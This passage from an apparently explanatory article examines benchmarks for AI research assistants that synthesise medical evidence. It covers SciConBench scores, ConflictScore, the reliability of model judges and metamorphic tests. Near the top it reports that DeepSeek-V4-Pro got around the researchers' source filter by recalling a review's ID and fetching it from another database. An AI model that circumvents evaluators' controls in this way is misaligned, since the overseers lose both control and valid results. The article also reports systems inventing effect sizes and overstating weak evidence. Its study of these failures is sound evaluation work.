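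Jung and colleagues therefore built a filter between the system and the web. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's library, have "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their title, or were published after the review in question. It also blocks any page that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, the filter had caught every copy of a review, and the few leaks came from indirect sources such as news stories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro later got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from another database. The researchers then blocked that route.

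The filter can block sound papers, because many of them mention Cochrane when they describe their methods. For most systems, it blocked only 1% to 7% of the pages they tried to open, so it probably did not lower their scores much.

When the filter hides reviews, a score measures whether a system can work out a conclusion from the studies. That ability matters when no review exists or when newer trials have made it outdated. In ordinary use, though, a good assistant should find the review and cite it, so benchmarks should publish scores with and without the filter. They could also add a harder test in which the system can find both an outdated review and a large trial that contradicts it, and has to recognize that the trial changes the answer.

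### Results on SciConBench

Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems on up to 268 reviews, all published after the systems' training data ended:

| System | F1 with reviews hidden | F1 with reviews available |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 0.237 | 0.351 |
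| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.220 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| DR Tulu | 0.145 | 0.175 |

Searching helped little when the reviews were hidden. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without search and 0.300 with filtered search. Gemini also scored higher without search, and Claude scored about the same either way.

In September 2026, the researchers tested seven newer models on 185 reviews with the filter on. GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 score of 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most reference facts (48%) but had the lowest precision (0.264), which brought its F1 down to 0.312. The reviews date from July 2025 onwards, so some may have been in the newer models' training data, which means the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The improvement from 0.337 to 0.411 is still encouraging. Princeton's *SciConBench* dashboard is updated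 every month with new reviews and models.

Omission was the larger problem in o3-deep-research's answers, which covered only 32% of the reference facts when the reviews were hidden from it. The relevant review supported 45% of the facts in the answers, contradicted 6% and did not address 49%. These scores therefore do not mean that most of what the systems wrote was false.

When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as answers, the conclusions scored 0.95. This shows that splitting and judging the facts lowers the score only a little. But 0.95 is not a fair target, because a second team of experts who reviewed the same trials would choose different details to report and would surely score lower. Nobody knows how much lower, but researchers could find out with little effort by scoring other teams' published reviews of the same questions.

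### Where the systems went wrong

Jung and colleagues read the full logs of 20 randomly chosen runs. In 18 of them, the system made mistakes in synthesis, the step of drawing a conclusion from the sources. Some systems claimed that a treatment works even after retrieving a review that described the evidence as "very uncertain". Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. In six runs, the system made mistakes in finding or choosing sources, such as opening older studies instead of better recent ones.

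The sample is small and may understate search problems, because a reader can easily spot an invented number in a log but can't see which studies the system never found.

A separate reading of 30 conclusions found similar faults. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, to be a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. A citation check could easily miss this mistake, because trials of the diet did find benefits for risk factors such as blood pressure.

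### Google and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use: Google's AI Overview, Google's AI Mode, and OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians. They could not filter these products' sources, so the reviews were available to all three.

| Product | F1 | Facts the review contradicted | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
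| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |

The alarming figures in the last column depend heavily on answer length. OpenEvidence's answers contained about 30 facts each and AI Overview's about 17, so OpenEvidence had more chances to make a mistake. Longer answers also give the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly labelled 1% of facts as contradicted, about 26% of 30-fact answers with no contradictions would appear to contain one (1 − 0.99³⁰). The share of contradicted facts is a fairer way to compare the products, though even one wrong fact can harm a patient who acts on it.

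Because the right answer was online, the researchers conclude that these products fail at synthesis. That is probably true of some answers, but a product may not have opened a review just because it was online. Each question also asked for the highest-quality evidence and an explicit discussion of its limits and contradictions, so answers to casual questions, which are less demanding, could be worse.

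### Does the answer admit that sources conflict?

SciConBench needs a finished review for every question. ConflictScore, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) present in *ConflictScore*, needs only the answer and the documents behind it. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The main score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, so lower is better. In an example with six claims, four had documents on both sides, which gives a score of 0.67. A second score measures how lopsided the conflict is:

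conflict ratio for a claim = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

The system averages this ratio over all claims. A claim with nine documents for it and one against has a ratio of 0.1.

Qualifying the claims in an answer can lower the answer's score, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a page about severe allergies, but "most people should get vaccinated, though some with severe allergies should not" agrees with both that page and general advice to vaccinate.

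On 2,293 test items, the method detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.94. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports from 100 sets of conflicting web pages. About half the claims in these reports had documents on both sides (51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's score by only one percentage point and raised Qwen3's by two.

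These scores may make the reports look worse than they were. If a report says "one trial found a benefit, but a larger one did not", the method can split the sentence into two claims and count each as conflicted, although the sentence describes the disagreement well.

Telling a model about the conflicts did help it on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts, compared with 86.8% with only instructions to consider the evidence carefully. Three other models gained 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

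The revisions also introduced errors. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned, then changed its answer after reading that several pages called chewing illegal. ConflictScore encourages vote counting because it gives every document equal weight. For research questions, developers should weight documents by study quality and group reports of the same trial. Otherwise, a firm statement that ivermectin does not cut COVID deaths by 75% would score badly because of untrustworthy trials.

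### How reliable is the yardstick?

Two doctors labelled samples of facts for SciConBench, taking about six minutes per fact. They agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels (0.52 and 0.66 after correcting for chance agreement). Labelling is difficult partly because facts can be ambiguous. For example, the doctors disagreed about whether a passage saying that more intensive therapy after a stroke improves movement supports the claim that extra therapy "may provide added benefits".

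The model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but its accuracy is probably lower than reported. Jung and colleagues tried three models with many settings and kept the combination that did best on the same 123 or so facts they used to report its accuracy, so some of that success would have been luck. The judge also read only each review's abstract and plain-language summary, whereas the doctors could read the whole review.

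Model judges can also make the same errors as the models they grade. Models in the MedEvidence tests often reported no effect when the effect was uncertain, and a judge prone to the same error would accept those answers. Developers can reduce this risk by using judges from several companies and having experts check the facts the judges disagree on, though this won't catch errors that all the judges make.

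Researchers have begun testing judges in other ways. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) swaps the order of two answers or alters the grading instructions to see whether the verdict changes. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes one value in the source documents so that a faithful answer becomes unfaithful. A judge that passes the answer both before and after the change isn't checking it against the documents.

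Even a perfect judge would grade some answers wrongly if the reviews were wrong or out of date. Cochrane recommends checking for new studies about every two years. Most updates leave the conclusion unchanged, but some change it, as happened with the review of the device for closing a hole in the heart. The main benchmark is fairly safe from this problem because the filter hides studies published after the review. But in the test of Google and OpenEvidence, a product that correctly reported a newer trial could have lost points for contradicting the review.

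Outside medicine, there is much less to compare an answer with. The Campbell Collaboration publishes systematic reviews on education, crime and social policy, but far fewer than Cochrane does on health. For a question about the minimum wage, benchmark designers would have to choose among reviews that disagree. They could accept any conclusion within the range competent reviewers have reached and penalise answers that hide the disagreement.

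### Tests that need no reference answer

In fields without good reviews, a tester can change the evidence in a way that has a predictable effect and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and a survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), counts 70 studies that apply it to language models. The following changes would suit a search assistant:

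| Change to the studies | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| Put them in a different order | Stay the same |
| Add a second report of a trial already included | Stay the same |
| Add a small, weak study | Change very little |
| Mark one as retracted | Change as if that study were absent |

The four reading trials show how to set the expected change. Adding a second 64-pupil trial with an effect of 0.60 raises their fixed-effect average from 0.07 to 0.08 and their random-effects average from 0.16 to 0.23. The estimated gain is still small by either method, so an assistant that switched from "may improve reading slightly" to "improves reading substantially" would fail. But if the tester marks the 1,600-pupil trial as retracted, the fixed-effect average rises from 0.07 to 0.20 and its interval (0.04 to 0.37) no longer includes zero, so an assistant that kept its old wording would be ignoring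 the retraction.

Some models would probably fail the retraction test. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examined how ten models revise their answers after a supporting statement is withdrawn. On one dataset, accuracy ranged from under 1% to 98%. The models were all small or medium-sized and open, so leading assistants may do better. A tester could try them on real cases, for example by supplying the ivermectin trials from early 2021, marking the Egyptian one as withdrawn, and comparing the new answer with the corrected meta-analyses.

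Testers should first run the unchanged question several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. They varied a lot in the experiment by Yun, Kapoor and colleagues. Only changes well beyond this chance variation count as a reaction to the altered evidence.

Passing these tests doesn't make an answer correct. An assistant that always replied "the evidence is uncertain" would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, so testers need to include cases where it should change. Testers can't run most of the tests on a finished product unless the developer lets them control which documents it reads. Developers should give outside auditors that access and report results for citations and conclusions separately, since accurate links would offset a wrong conclusion in a single overall score.
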